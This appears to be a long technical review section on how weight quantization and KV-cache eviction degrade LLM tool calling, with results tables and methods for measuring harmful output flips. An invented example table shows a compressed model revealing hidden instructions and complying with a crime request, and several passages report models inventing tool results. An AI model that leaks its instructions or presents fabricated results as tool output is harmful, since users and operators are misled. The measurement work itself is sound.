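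On telecom tasks, Gemma-4-31B scored 66.7% with 16-bit weights and 65.4% with 4-bit weights, a smaller difference than the 1.5-point change from repeating a run. But the share of its calls that named an unavailable tool rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. Of the 4-bit model's 1,646 calls to unavailable tools, only three used a name that the 16-bit model had never used. Nearly all the names belonged to real tools that only the customer could use, such as a switch for airplane mode.

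The benchmark allows ten failed calls before it ends an episode, so the agent can recover from some mistakes. Jang and colleagues recalculated the scores from their logs, counting an episode as a success only if it stayed within a lower limit. The gap between the 16-bit and 4-bit models grew from 1.3 points with ten allowed failures to 7.5 with five and 16.7 with two. They did not rerun the agent under the stricter limits, where it might have behaved differently. Still, compression will probably harm a service that can't retry calls more than the original score suggests.

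Errors rose significantly in only two of the ten combinations of model and domain, and the second rise was small, from 0.26% to 1.21% of calls. Qwen-3.6-27B's error rate barely changed, from 0.38% to 0.47%. In the retail domain, calls with identifiers that matched no record did not increase significantly for any model. That count excludes wrong identifiers that belong to another customer, which are more dangerous.

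### Three Polish-language models

*Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (Prejzner, 2026) tested weight quantization with Polish requests and English tool schemas. The 67 tasks used five weather tools, and many required a chain of calls, each depending on the one before. The models tested include Bielik-11B, Bielik-Minitron-7B, which is a pruned and retrained version of it, and PLLuM-8B, which comes from a different family. The table shows the share of tasks passed at each nominal bit width.

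| Model | 8-bit | 6-bit | 5-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 80.6% | 83.6% | 74.6% | 53.7% | 71.6% | 4.5% |
| Bielik-Minitron-7B | 44.8% | 46.3% | 52.2% | 50.7% | 46.3% | 14.9% |
| PLLuM-8B | 19.4% | 17.9% | 10.4% | 22.4% | 22.4% | 1.5% |

All three models collapsed between 3 and 2 bits. The 11B model's dip at 4 bits, though it looks large, was not statistically significant after corrections for repeated prompts and multiple comparisons. The study has no 16-bit runs, so it can't show how much performance the models had already lost at 8 bits.

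The models failed in different ways. In 37 of its 64 failures at 2 bits, the 11B model gave a final answer at the first step without calling a tool, in a format that a parser would have accepted. In all but one of those answers, it reported a temperature, a forecast or a sent alert that no tool had produced, and 18 followed the pattern of an example sentence in the system prompt. The 7B model tended to continue for longer at 2 bits, and at 3 bits it used all its available steps in 27 of its 36 failures.

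Some failures were formatting faults. On three prompts that each needed three different tools, the 8-bit 7B model got the first two calls right but put the third tool's name in the wrong field, so the parser rejected the call. Automatic repair fixed five of the six affected task slots. Repair can do little for PLLuM at 8 bits, because its output already parsed on 84% of steps, yet it passed only 19% of the tasks.

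Prejzner also found that the scoring could create a false result. In an early version, some expected answers had awkward decimals such as 7.76, and a model that reasonably rounded an intermediate figure failed, so the collapse seemed to start between 4 and 3 bits. After Prejzner chose values unaffected by rounding, that drop was no longer significant. In a separate set of arithmetic tasks, the checker rejected answers that had the right value but were written as numbers instead of text, the reverse of the payment example.

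### Recovering when a tool fails

Agents also have to recover when a tool fails temporarily. In *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, Hu (2026) made one required call fail and let an identical second attempt succeed. Hu compared 8-bit and 4-bit weights in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on twenty order-management tasks, with five system prompts. The table shows the 8-bit version's recovery rate minus the 4-bit version's, in percentage points, on tasks that both versions could complete when nothing failed.

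| Model | Prompt 0 | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | +20.2 | +3.9 | +4.4 | +4.2 | 0 |
| Qwen | +8.3 | −3.3 | −10.0 | −50.0 | +35.0 |

For Qwen, changing the prompt turned a large advantage for 4 bits into a large advantage for 8 bits. Each comparison covers only 4 to 20 tasks, and the prompts differ in several ways at once, so the results don't show which instruction matters. They do show that operators have to test with the prompt they will use.

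The choice of tasks and scoring matters as well. These are the results for Llama with prompt 4, again as the 8-bit version's advantage in points:

| Tasks compared | Tolerant scoring | Strict scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Each version on the tasks it could do without a fault | −17.5 | −42.9 |
| Tasks that both versions could do without a fault | 0 | −33.3 |
| All twenty tasks | +28.3 | −15.0 |

The tolerant column changes sign because the 8-bit version could do 19 tasks without a fault and the 4-bit version only 10, so the top row compares the two versions on different sets of tasks. Strict scoring accepts only pure JSON with a plain number as the answer. The 8-bit version submitted an arithmetic expression such as 200.0 * 0.5 in 30 of its 38 successful runs, and the 4-bit version did so in 3 of 20. Whether that counts as a failure depends on the program that receives the answer.

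Hu also tested Llama at 2 bits, where it wrote well-formed calls in 102 of 120 fault-free episodes but solved too few tasks to qualify for the recovery test. It usually repeated one call until it ran out of steps. At 3 bits with prompt 1, the model recovered from none of its 32 failures, and in 31 of them it reported the temporary fault as permanent. The repeated calls and incorrect reports may still be valid JSON.

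### Agents that lose part of their own history

An agent's cache fills up with its own reasoning, tool calls and results. Eviction can remove something the agent found ten steps ago and needs now. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *StepKV*, studied this in agents that answer questions by searching for evidence. They protected the prompt and the question and evicted only from the history that followed. With full memory, Qwen2.5-7B gave exactly the right answer to 26.4% of the HotpotQA questions and Llama-3.1-8B to 25.3%. With eviction, the scores were:

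| Method | Qwen, 50% retained | Qwen, 20% retained | Llama, 50% retained | Llama, 20% retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H2O | 12.0% | 1.5% | 11.8% | 0.5% |
| TOVA | 10.1% | 0.7% | 13.3% | 0.6% |
| StepKV | 23.2% | 18.1% | 25.1% | 19.9% |

StepKV gives every token from the same step a shared score and adds it to the token's own importance:

$$P_i=\alpha T_i+\beta S_k,$$

where T_i is the importance of token i, S_k the usefulness of the step k that produced it, and α and β set the balance. A step scores higher if it returned usable and new information and did not repeat an earlier action. Its score rises later if new results overlap with what it found. An old search result can therefore survive even when the model has paid it little attention recently.

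StepKV also waits until a step is finished before evicting anything, which may account for part of its lead. In a separate test, removing the step scores lowered Qwen's HotpotQA result by 5.6 points, about half of StepKV's lead over H2O at 50%. The study scores final answers, so it's unclear how many of the lost correct answers involved a broken search call.

Compression can also make an agent take more turns with little change in its final score. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Online KV Cache Compaction for LLM Agents*, compressed each completed turn of a search agent to 20% of its length. They waited one turn before compressing, and used the model's attention during that turn to decide what to keep. On a benchmark of difficult searches, Qwen3.5-27B scored 52.5% without compression and 52.0% with this eviction method, but its average number of turns rose from 18 to 31. Gemma-4-31B's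 score rose from 48.8% to 50.8%, and its average number of turns rose from 13 to 18. Some of Gemma's uncompressed runs ran out of memory, which helps explain why it scored higher with compression.

The agents seem to have made up for lost information by looking it up again. In one comparison, the share of searches that nearly duplicated an earlier one rose from 11.7% to 21.3%. Repeating searches is acceptable for a search agent, and compression still let the larger models handle more questions per hour. Repeating actions would be a problem for an agent that sends payments, since it might send a forgotten payment twice. Liu and colleagues did not test tasks that change the outside world.

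### Kimi K2 on different hosts

Comparing companies that host the same open model shows how often tool calls can break in practice, but not how much of the damage comes from compression. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the replies with those from its own service. The table gives some results from Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* for Kimi K2-0905, tested on 15 November 2025. "Agreement" is an F1 score for how closely the host's model matches the official one on when to call a tool.

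| Host or software | Tool calls | Calls that fit the schema | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100% | – |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 100% | at least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 69.5% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84.5% | 50.6% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 76.0% | at least 80% |
| Together | 1,266 | 72.0% | at least 80% |

The schema figure alone is not enough. In Groq's row, every call was valid, but Groq differed from the official service in when it made them. Some difference is normal because the model samples its replies at random, and Moonshot AI's own service averaged only 84% when tested repeatedly.

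The comparison doesn't report the precision of each host's weights or cache, and there are many other possible explanations. Moonshot AI advises hosts to use current software versions, correct the labels of earlier tool calls, and constrain the output to the schema. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many reports of odd benchmark scores to wrong decoding settings. But the company's newer test suite includes long mathematics problems, partly to catch cache bugs and quantization damage that short tests miss.

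vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces failures in an early test of Kimi K2 to ordinary software faults. Running on vLLM, the model produced only 218 valid calls, compared with 1,286 on the official service. vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply, inserted stray text where an earlier message was empty, and discarded calls whose labels had a slightly different format. Fixing the prompt raised the number of valid calls to 1,007 out of 1,325, as shown in the table. Many of the remaining failures were calls to tools that the current request did not offer, which the official service prevents by constraining the output. Several hosts had similar scores of 72% to 76%, so they may simply have lacked this safeguard.

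### What constrained decoding can and cannot prevent

Constrained decoding stops a model from writing output in the wrong form. Before each token, software works out which tokens could continue a valid output and sets the probability of all others to zero. If A is the set of allowed tokens and p(t) the model's original probability for token t, the new probability is

$$p'(t)=\frac{p(t)}{\sum_{u\in A}p(u)}\quad\text{for } t\in A,\qquad p'(t)=0\quad\text{otherwise}.$$

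A complete output can then be guaranteed to parse and fit the schema, and the model can't name a tool that isn't on the list. Jang and colleagues point out that this would eliminate the main error they found in Gemma.

Restricting the model to valid tool calls would not make it choose correctly. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability to an unavailable tool, 30% to one that opens an invoice and 10% to one that pays it, and treat each name as a single token. After the constraint removes the unavailable tool, the other two have probabilities of 75% and 25%. The model then makes a valid call that may be wrong, and nothing signals a problem. Without the constraint, the most likely choice would have produced an error message, and the model could have tried again. The constraint would also allow a wrong payment amount, because 1250.00 and 12500.00 are both valid numbers.

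A badly placed constraint can also prevent tool use. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (Ye and Lin, 2026) describes an agent that extracts figures from the datasheets of electronic components and must give its final answer in a JSON schema. On one open-weights system, the software enforced the schema from the first token, which blocked the token that begins a tool call. The model, a version of Qwen, never opened the datasheets. It filled in the schema's fields with invented source text and still passed the check on every value.

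The values were right, presumably because the model knew or guessed them, so neither the schema nor the answer check could reveal the problem, but a log showing zero tool calls did. Ye and Lin fixed it by having the model submit its final answer through a tool call as well. Compression was not involved, but an operator could introduce the same fault by adding constrained decoding to repair a compressed model's output.

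### From one call to fifty

A small failure rate per call becomes a large one over a long task. If each call fails with probability p and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n calls is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each call independently has a 0.5% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 4.9% over 10 calls, 22% over 50 and 63% over 200. To keep that risk at 1% over 50 calls, the failure rate would have to be about 0.02%, or one call in 5,000.

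Real failures are unlikely to be independent. If 0.5% of calls fail, tasks with 50 calls average 0.25 failures each. That affects 25% of tasks if no task has more than one failure, but only 2.5% if failures always come ten at a time. Eviction could easily cause such clusters, because it puts every later call that needs a deleted fact at risk.

In the τ²-bench logs, failed tool calls cluster strongly within episodes even before quantization. With 16-bit weights, Gemma made about seven calls per episode, and a fifth of them failed. If the failures had been independent, about 2 of the 456 episodes would have had five or more, but Jang and colleagues counted 51. Longer episodes explain some of this excess, but even with ten calls in every episode, independent failures would produce only about 15 such episodes.

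An early mistake can also make later ones more likely. Kimi K2 sometimes copied a faulty label from an earlier call, and a wrong action can leave a file or an account in a state that the next call isn't designed to handle. In the main TRACE experiment, every turn started from a correct history, and Qwen2.5-7B with its full cache succeeded on 49.2% of turns. When Luo and colleagues let the model continue from its own calls on 100 of the tasks, it succeeded on only 23.3% of turns and completed 6 tasks. Measuring each call from a correct history can therefore greatly underestimate the failure rate in a long task.

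Some failed calls do little harm. At both 16 and 4 bits, Gemma still completed 55% of the telecom episodes in which at least one call had failed, because the error messages gave it a chance to correct itself. A payment of the wrong amount produces no error message, so the model doesn't get that chance.

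## What should be measured when only the memory budget changes?

An operator can measure what compression does to a model by running the same requests at several memory budgets and comparing the outcomes for each request. The comparison needs careful controls because a server restart or a change in how the answers are read can also turn a success into a failure.

### The paired budget sweep

The procedure has six steps:

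1. Fix the model, the prompts, the decoding settings and the scorer, as well as the serving software and the number of requests it processes together (the batch size).
2. Run the full-memory reference on every request, and keep the complete outputs as well as the scores.
3. Run the same requests at every budget.
4. Classify each outcome by kind, such as a wrong value or a lost refusal, and by severity.
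5. Plot the rate of harmful flips against the budget.
6. Where the rate jumps, test more budgets on either side and read the outputs that changed.

*How Query Visibility Changes KV-Cache Compression Rankings* (2026), a comparison of eviction methods, has a similar design. It tests every method on the same 650 questions, using greedy decoding and the same length limit, with 75%, 50%, 25% or 10% of the cache retained and a full-cache run as the baseline. The study compares different methods at each budget, whereas an operator who has already chosen a method would compare budgets for that method.

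Operators often compress the cache to serve more users at once, so the memory budget and the batch size tend to change together. Holding the batch size fixed isolates the effect of compression. A second run at the planned batch size then shows what users will get.

The choice of prompts can matter even more. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) compressed a small model that picks one of several named options. Rounding its weights to 4 bits changed 4.3% of its decisions on items like its training data, but 21.4% on questions from public benchmarks. The model was close to guessing on the benchmark questions, so many of its choices were easy to overturn. Still, a test set that is easier or more familiar than the prompts the model gets in real use will probably make compression look safer than it is.

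Step 4 should have a separate category for outputs that never finish. In *AvoKV-E* (2026), a study of eviction during long reasoning, a model with its full cache finished essentially all of 500 mathematics problems within 32,000 tokens. With the eviction method R-KV, the model hit that limit on 105 problems at the tightest of three budgets and on 60 at the loosest. Recording these outputs only as wrong answers hides the failure to finish, which also ties up the server.

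### Ten requests at four budgets

Let A_i(b) be 1 if the outcome of request i is acceptable at budget b, and 0 if it is not. The harmful-flip rate is the share of acceptable reference outcomes that become unacceptable:

$$h(b)=\frac{\#\{i: A_i(\text{full})=1 \text{ and } A_i(b)=0\}}{\#\{i: A_i(\text{full})=1\}}$$

Here b stands for the budget, whereas earlier it stood for the share of broken answers. The refusal-flip rate is the special case where the acceptable outcome is a refusal. The table shows an invented sweep over budgets.

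| Request | 100% retained | 75% | 50% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Summarize a report | ok | ok | ok | ok |
| 2. Translate a letter | ok | ok | ok | ok |
| 3. Return a list as JSON | ok | ok | ok | does not parse |
| 4. Find a renewal date | ok | ok | wrong date | wrong date |
| 5. Pay an invoice | ok | wrong amount | wrong amount | wrong amount |
| 6. Reveal the hidden instructions | ok (refuses) | ok | reveals them | ok |
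| 7. Help with a crime | ok (refuses) | ok | ok | complies |
| 8. Solve a maths problem | ok | ok | ok | never finishes |
| 9. Name an author | wrong name | wrong name | ok | wrong name |
| 10. Add figures from two files | wrong total | wrong total | wrong total | wrong total |
| Acceptable outcomes | 8 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Harmful flips | – | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| h(b) | – | 12.5% | 37.5% | 62.5% |

The denominator is always eight because requests 9 and 10 had already failed at full memory. At 50%, three requests that had succeeded now fail, but request 9 now succeeds, so the number of acceptable outcomes falls by only two.

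If only requests 5, 6 and 7 can do serious harm, the rate of serious flips is one in eight at the 75% budget and two in eight at both 50% and 25%. The 50% and 25% budgets have the same rate, but they fail on different requests.

Request 6 fails at 50% and recovers at 25%, much like the disclosure curve described earlier. If a method ranks the prompt's tokens once and keeps the top ones, everything it keeps at 25% is also in the cache at 50%. A recovery must therefore come from losing something, such as the secret text or a distracting passage, rather than from getting evidence back.

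The plot can show which budgets to test next. In the TOVA results reported earlier, the rate of lost answers rose from 5.0% at 50% retained to 22.0% at 25%, so sensible budgets to add would be 45%, 40%, 35% and 30%. A few tokens may explain such a jump. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Value-Aware KV Eviction Help?*, compared eviction methods at tight budgets and found that the methods mostly keep the same tokens and differ near the cut-off. Exchanging only the decisions near the cut-off closed most of the gap between a weaker method and a stronger one, while random exchanges of the same size did not. Comparing the tokens kept at budgets just above and just below a jump may therefore reveal which tokens the lost answers depended on.

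### How many outcomes change without compression?

Some outcomes change even when the memory budget stays the same. Processors add many numbers in parallel and round as they go, so the total depends slightly on the order of addition. That order can vary with the batch size, the software and sometimes a restart. If two tokens are nearly tied, the difference can decide which one the model writes. The noise floor is the rate at which outcomes flip for these reasons alone.

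In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) ran two Cloudflare models, Clef-flash (9 billion parameters) and Clef (27 billion), on the same 2,400 questions under different conditions. Both models choose one answer from a fixed set, and the table gives the number of decisions that changed. The serving programs included vLLM and llama.cpp. The compression applied to the weights, and in the FP8 and NVFP4 formats also to intermediate values, but not to the KV cache.

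| What changed | Clef-flash | Clef |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of llama.cpp, 16-bit | 0 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, 16-bit | 0 | 4 |
| Restart of vLLM, 8-bit (FP8) | 5 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, 4-bit (NVFP4) | 20 | 22 |
| Different engine, 16-bit | 6 or 8 | 16 or 13 |
| Batch size from 1 to 8, 16-bit | 8 | 15 |
| Different low-level routine for some layers, 16-bit | 10 | 14 |
| 16-bit to 8-bit, llama.cpp (Q8_0) | 21 | 25 |
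| 16-bit to 8-bit, vLLM (FP8) | 51 | 39 |
| 16-bit to 4-bit, llama.cpp (Q4_K_M) | 139 | 84 |
| 16-bit to 4-bit, vLLM (NVFP4) | 139 | 136 |

The effect of 4-bit quantization is clearly larger than the noise. The effect of the milder 8-bit format in llama.cpp is not, when compared with the noisiest restart, but llama.cpp repeated every result exactly, so its 21 and 25 flips do come from quantization. The noise floor therefore has to be measured with the same engine and format as the run under test. It also varies between models. The 8-bit vLLM version was noisier than the 16-bit one for Clef-flash but quieter for Clef.

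One repeat may not be enough to show how much restarting a model changes its decisions. The researchers started the 4-bit vLLM version of Clef three times. The second and third runs differed from each other on 4 decisions, but each differed from the first on 22. All three differed from the 16-bit reference on nearly the same number of decisions (137, 139 and 137), so restarting mainly affected which decisions changed.

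For a budget sweep, let h₀ be the largest harmful-flip rate between repeated runs at the same budget. The part that an operator can put down to compression is then roughly

$$\text{excess}(b)=h(b)-h_0.$$

If 2.0% of acceptable outcomes become failures at a 50% memory budget and 0.8% become failures when the operator only restarts the server, the excess is 1.2 percentage points. Without the repeat run after the restart, the operator would attribute the full 2.0% to compression.

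The subtraction is only an estimate, because sources of change can cancel on some requests and reinforce each other on others. Clef-flash at 8 bits in vLLM differed from the 16-bit version in the same engine on 51 decisions, but from a 16-bit version in another engine on only 47, so changing both precision and engine gave fewer flips than changing precision alone. The operator also can't tell from the excess which individual failures came from compression, but can investigate by rerunning the requests that flipped. A request that fails five times out of five at 50% and never at full memory is a much clearer case than one that fails three times at 50% and twice at full memory.

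Blagojevich and Sunderland measured their noise floors on one device with two related models, and most of the floors are based on a single pair of runs. Other systems may be less noisy. When Khan and Tiwari changed the batch size and item order for their small model, none of its 2,294 decisions changed.

### Leftovers from earlier requests

Long conversations can be much noisier than single decisions. Serving software often keeps the KV cache from one request and reuses it when another request begins with the same text. Patodiya (2026), in *Same Request, Different Answer*, tested this reuse on 80 multi-turn tool-use tasks, with greedy decoding and one request at a time. With reuse off, repeated runs matched in every token. Turning it on changed the output of Qwen2.5-7B in llama.cpp in 37.4% of episodes with 16-bit weights and 82.5% with 4-bit weights, although the KV cache stayed at 16 bits.

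Outputs can change without getting worse overall. In a separate test on mathematics problems, some answers went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no measurable change in accuracy. But if cache reuse stays on during a sweep of memory budgets, the sweep may compare a request that started with an empty cache at one budget with a request that inherited old entries at another. A smaller budget might also change which old entries the server still holds. Turning reuse off, or resetting the server to the same state before each run, removes the problem.

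Operators can also get repeatable results by running vLLM in a mode that fixes the order of additions. Lu and Ni (2026) tested this mode in *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* and found that it ran at 0.55 times the normal speed, which may be acceptable for a test but too slow for live traffic.

Another reason to run the reference at the precision the operator already uses is that results can become unstable at higher precision. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) measured how far models rely on knowledge of later events when they answer financial questions tied to a specific date. For one model first tested at 8 bits, the estimate held at 4 bits but was no longer stable at 16 bits.

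### Perplexity, KL divergence and total variation

Harmful flips are rare at mild budgets, so counting them takes many requests. The model's probabilities can shift before any answer changes, and every token supplies a measurement. Suppose the full-memory and compressed models read the same text of T tokens. At position t, they give token v the probabilities p_t(v) and q_t(v), and the token actually there is y_t. Four common measures are:

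$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log q_t(y_t)\right)$$

$$\text{KL divergence}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_v p_t(v)\,\bigl(\log p_t(v)-\log q_t(v)\bigr)$$

$$\text{total variation}=\frac{1}{2T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_v\bigl|q_t(v)-p_t(v)\bigr|$$

$$\text{top-token flips}=\frac{1}{T}\,\#\{t:\text{the most probable token differs}\}$$

Perplexity uses only the probability of the token that actually comes next in the text, and gains at some positions can cancel losses at others. KL divergence and total variation compare the probabilities of all possible next tokens before and after compression. Neither can be negative at any position, so changes at different positions don't cancel. Total variation is the amount of probability that moves from some tokens to others. KL divergence gives extra weight to tokens whose probability falls sharply, and is measured in nats when computed with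 natural logarithms.

Two invented cases with only two possible tokens show how the measures differ:

| Probabilities before | Probabilities after | Total variation | KL divergence | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.020 | changes |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.85 and 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.051 | stays the same |

The same amount of probability moves in both cases, but the top token changes only in the case where the top two tokens had nearly equal probability. KL divergence is larger in the other case, where the top token stays the same.

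These measures also have a noise floor. Lu and Ni found that changing only the order of additions in Qwen3-8B produced a KL divergence of 0.17 to 0.22 nats per sequence, summed over its tokens. Quantizing that model's weights to 4 bits produced 29.7 nats on other texts, which is far above the floor, but the divergence from a mild cache setting might not be.

### From total variation to changed tokens

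*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared total variation with the rate of top-token flips across 802 altered versions of 19 open models on five sets of text. The alterations included weight and KV-cache quantization, pruning, layer removal and random noise. The flip rate divided by total variation had a median of 1.05, and 95% of the ratios were between 0.89 and 1.29. A total variation of 0.02 therefore means that about 2% of the top tokens have changed.

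KL divergence is harder to interpret. The share of top tokens that change is roughly proportional to its square root, but the multiplier ranged from 0.13 to 0.565 depending on the model and the text. A KL divergence of 0.04 nats per token could therefore mean that between 2.6% and 11.3% of the top tokens changed.

Most of the variation between texts comes from averaging. Suppose two texts of 100 tokens each have an average KL divergence of 0.01. If every token in the first text has a divergence of 0.01, about five top tokens would change at the ratios Felicio measured. If one token in the second text has a divergence of 1 and the rest have zero, at most one top token can change. GSM8K solutions resemble the second text because the model is nearly certain of most tokens, and most of the divergence comes from a few. In ordinary prose, the uncertainty is spread more evenly across tokens.

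Felicio also compared pairs of altered models whose flip rates differed by at least 10%, and counted how often each measure gave the lower score to the model with more flips. When the pairs came from different models and texts, KL divergence misordered 10.8% of them and total variation 1.3%. With the same model and text, KL divergence misordered only 0.2%. KL divergence is therefore a reasonable way to rank budgets within one sweep, but a poor universal limit, such as a rule borrowed from another paper that anything below 0.01 is safe.

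The ratio is less certain to be near one for eviction, which Felicio did not test. In Khan and Tiwari's small model, total variation tracked flips when they rounded weights but not when they deleted layers. In Felicio's much larger models, removing layers caused only small departures from one. The evidence on deleting layers is therefore mixed, and it may not apply to eviction, which deletes cache entries instead. An operator who uses eviction should check the ratio on a few hundred prompts before relying on it.

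### What a changed token costs

None of these measures reflects the effect of a changed token. Replacing "large" with "big" counts as one flip, and so does changing the first digit of a payment. Felicio reports two ways of pruning Gemma-3-4B that changed nearly the same share of tokens on GSM8K, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8. The measures are also computed with both models reading the same text, so they don't capture how an early change affects everything the model writes afterwards.

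Blagojevich and Sunderland's results show how much the overall flip rate can differ from h(b). On a larger set of 31,275 questions, the 4-bit llama.cpp version of Clef changed 1,000 decisions: 436 from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right, and 134 from one wrong answer to another. The model originally answered about 26,200 questions correctly, so the harmful-flip rate was about 1.7%, roughly half the overall flip rate of 3.2%.

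The full-memory model's confidence can suggest where flips are likely. In Clef-flash, the top answer had a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of the questions, and these questions accounted for 86% of the flips in the 4-bit vLLM version. But that version also changed 11 of the 18,125 answers in which the full-memory model was at least 90% confident. Testing only the uncertain requests would miss failures like these, which users least expect.

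A high KL divergence or total variation is a good reason to reject a budget early, or at least to examine it closely. Even when these values are low, the operator still has to count harmful flips and consider how much harm they would cause before approving the budget.

### When the scorer is at fault

A scoring program can create false flips. Singh's GSM8K accuracy rose from 0.232 to 0.566 on identical outputs when a more tolerant program replaced the strict answer filter. The strict filter required a plain number after a row of hash marks, so it rejected answers with a dollar sign, such as "$18", which the model often wrote. It rejected 617 of 1,000 responses, and the more tolerant program scored 336 of those as correct.

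In a budget sweep, such a filter could count harm or improvement where there is none. If the full-memory model writes "18" and the compressed model writes "$18", the strict filter counts a harmful flip, although both answers are right. If the compressed model instead drops the dollar sign, the filter counts an improvement. Using the same scorer for both runs doesn't solve this, because compression can change the format of an answer as well as its content.

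The operator can check for this problem without running the model again by scoring the saved outputs with a second program and looking at the requests on which the two programs disagree. People should also read a sample of the flips without knowing which budget produced which output, along with some outcomes that did not flip, since a scorer can miss real failures as well as report false ones. A dollar sign may be a real failure if the format matters to the program that receives the answer, but it belongs in a different category from bad arithmetic.

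### Faults that appear only in live service

Even a careful sweep can miss a fault that depends on conditions in live service. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described three bugs that had made its Claude models worse for some users. One involved approximate top-k, a fast method for finding the most probable next tokens. A compiler fault sometimes made it return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

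Approximate top-k, like KV cache compression, was a shortcut that should have had almost no effect on quality, though none of the three bugs involved a compressed cache. Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the degradation users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

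Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a later case that is closer to eviction, although the software removed text from the conversation rather than entries from a KV cache. In March 2026, the company changed its coding agent to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it delete the reasoning again on every later turn, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle, so a test that always starts a new conversation would not have found it.

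Tests that compare memory budgets should include the batch sizes, long conversations and resumed sessions that occur in real use. Some of these tests also have to run on the live system, as Anthropic decided to do with its own quality tests after the 2025 faults.

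## How many tests does it take to rule out a rare failure?

A budget sweep measures how many requests compression breaks, how many it repairs, and how many of the failures are severe. Researchers can use these counts to answer three different questions.

- Is there evidence that compression lowers accuracy?
- Is the change in average accuracy smaller than a margin fixed in advance?
- Is the rate of severe failures below a stated limit?

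Each question needs its own test, and a good result on one doesn't settle the others. The results in this table are invented.

| Result | Evidence of lower accuracy? | Change within 1 point? | Severe failures below 0.1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 requests: 300 broken, 300 repaired, 20 severe failures | No | Yes | No |
| 10,000 requests: 60 broken, 10 repaired, none severe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 100 requests: 3 broken, 3 repaired, none severe | No | Not shown | Not shown |

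The model with 20 severe failures passes both tests of average accuracy. The 100-request test finds nothing wrong, but it is too small to rule out rare failures.

### McNemar's test for evidence of harm

To look for a loss of accuracy, an operator needs only the requests whose outcome changed. If compression doesn't affect accuracy overall, each of these is as likely to be a repair as a break, like the toss of a coin. Let B be the number of broken requests and G the number repaired. The exact one-sided McNemar test calculates the chance of at least B breaks among B + G fair tosses:

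$$p=\frac{1}{2^{B+G}}\sum_{k=B}^{B+G}\binom{B+G}{k}$$

Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests change, with 8 broken and 2 repaired. If breaks and repairs were equally likely, the chance of 8 or more breaks would be (45 + 10 + 1)/1,024, or 5.5%, slightly above the usual 5% threshold. The chance of 9 or more would be 11/1,024, or 1.1%, so 9 breaks and 1 repair would be significant. The 990 unchanged requests don't affect the calculation. Five changes are enough for a significant result if all five are breaks (1/32, or 3.1%).

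Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, applied this test to compressed models. They ran several versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the same 25,282 questions from six benchmarks and compared each with the 16-bit original.

| Version | Broken | Repaired | Churn | Net change (points) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, run again | 163 | 168 | 1.3% | +0.02 | 0.63 |
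| Weights and intermediate values at 8 bits (FP8) | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.7% | +0.04 | 0.60 |
| KV cache and attention at 8 bits (FP8) | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.0% | −0.79 | 0.00002 |
| Weights at 4 bits | 1,816 | 1,378 | 12.6% | −1.73 | below 0.00001 |

Quantizing the cache and attention changed about as many outcomes as quantizing the weights and intermediate values to 8 bits, but only quantizing the cache and attention clearly lowered accuracy. A rule that rejects any model with more than 5% churn, or changed outcomes, would have rejected both. Kübler and colleagues therefore argue that churn alone is not evidence of a worse model, especially since changing only the hardware or serving software altered up to 2.8% of outcomes. They are right about average accuracy, but the test doesn't address whether the 1,095 newly wrong answers matter.

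Comparing the models question by question also makes small losses easier to detect. The 0.79-point drop had a standard error of 0.19 points. Treating the two runs as unrelated samples would raise the standard error to 0.44 points, because it ignores how often the models agree.

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real loss. For a true loss δ, churn c and N requests, it is approximately

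$$\text{power}=1-\Phi\left(1.645-\delta\sqrt{N/c}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a loss of 0.79 points and 9% churn, a test on 1,000 requests would detect the loss only about a fifth of the time. Reaching 80% takes about 9,000 requests, and 25,282 give more than 99%.

Only changed answers count in this test, so Kübler and colleagues suggest removing questions whose answers are unlikely to change. They ran the original model ten times with some randomness on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and dropped the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This removed almost half of the set but kept 89% of the changes caused by the quantized cache. The smaller set is suitable for testing average accuracy but not for finding rare failures, because confident answers sometimes change too.

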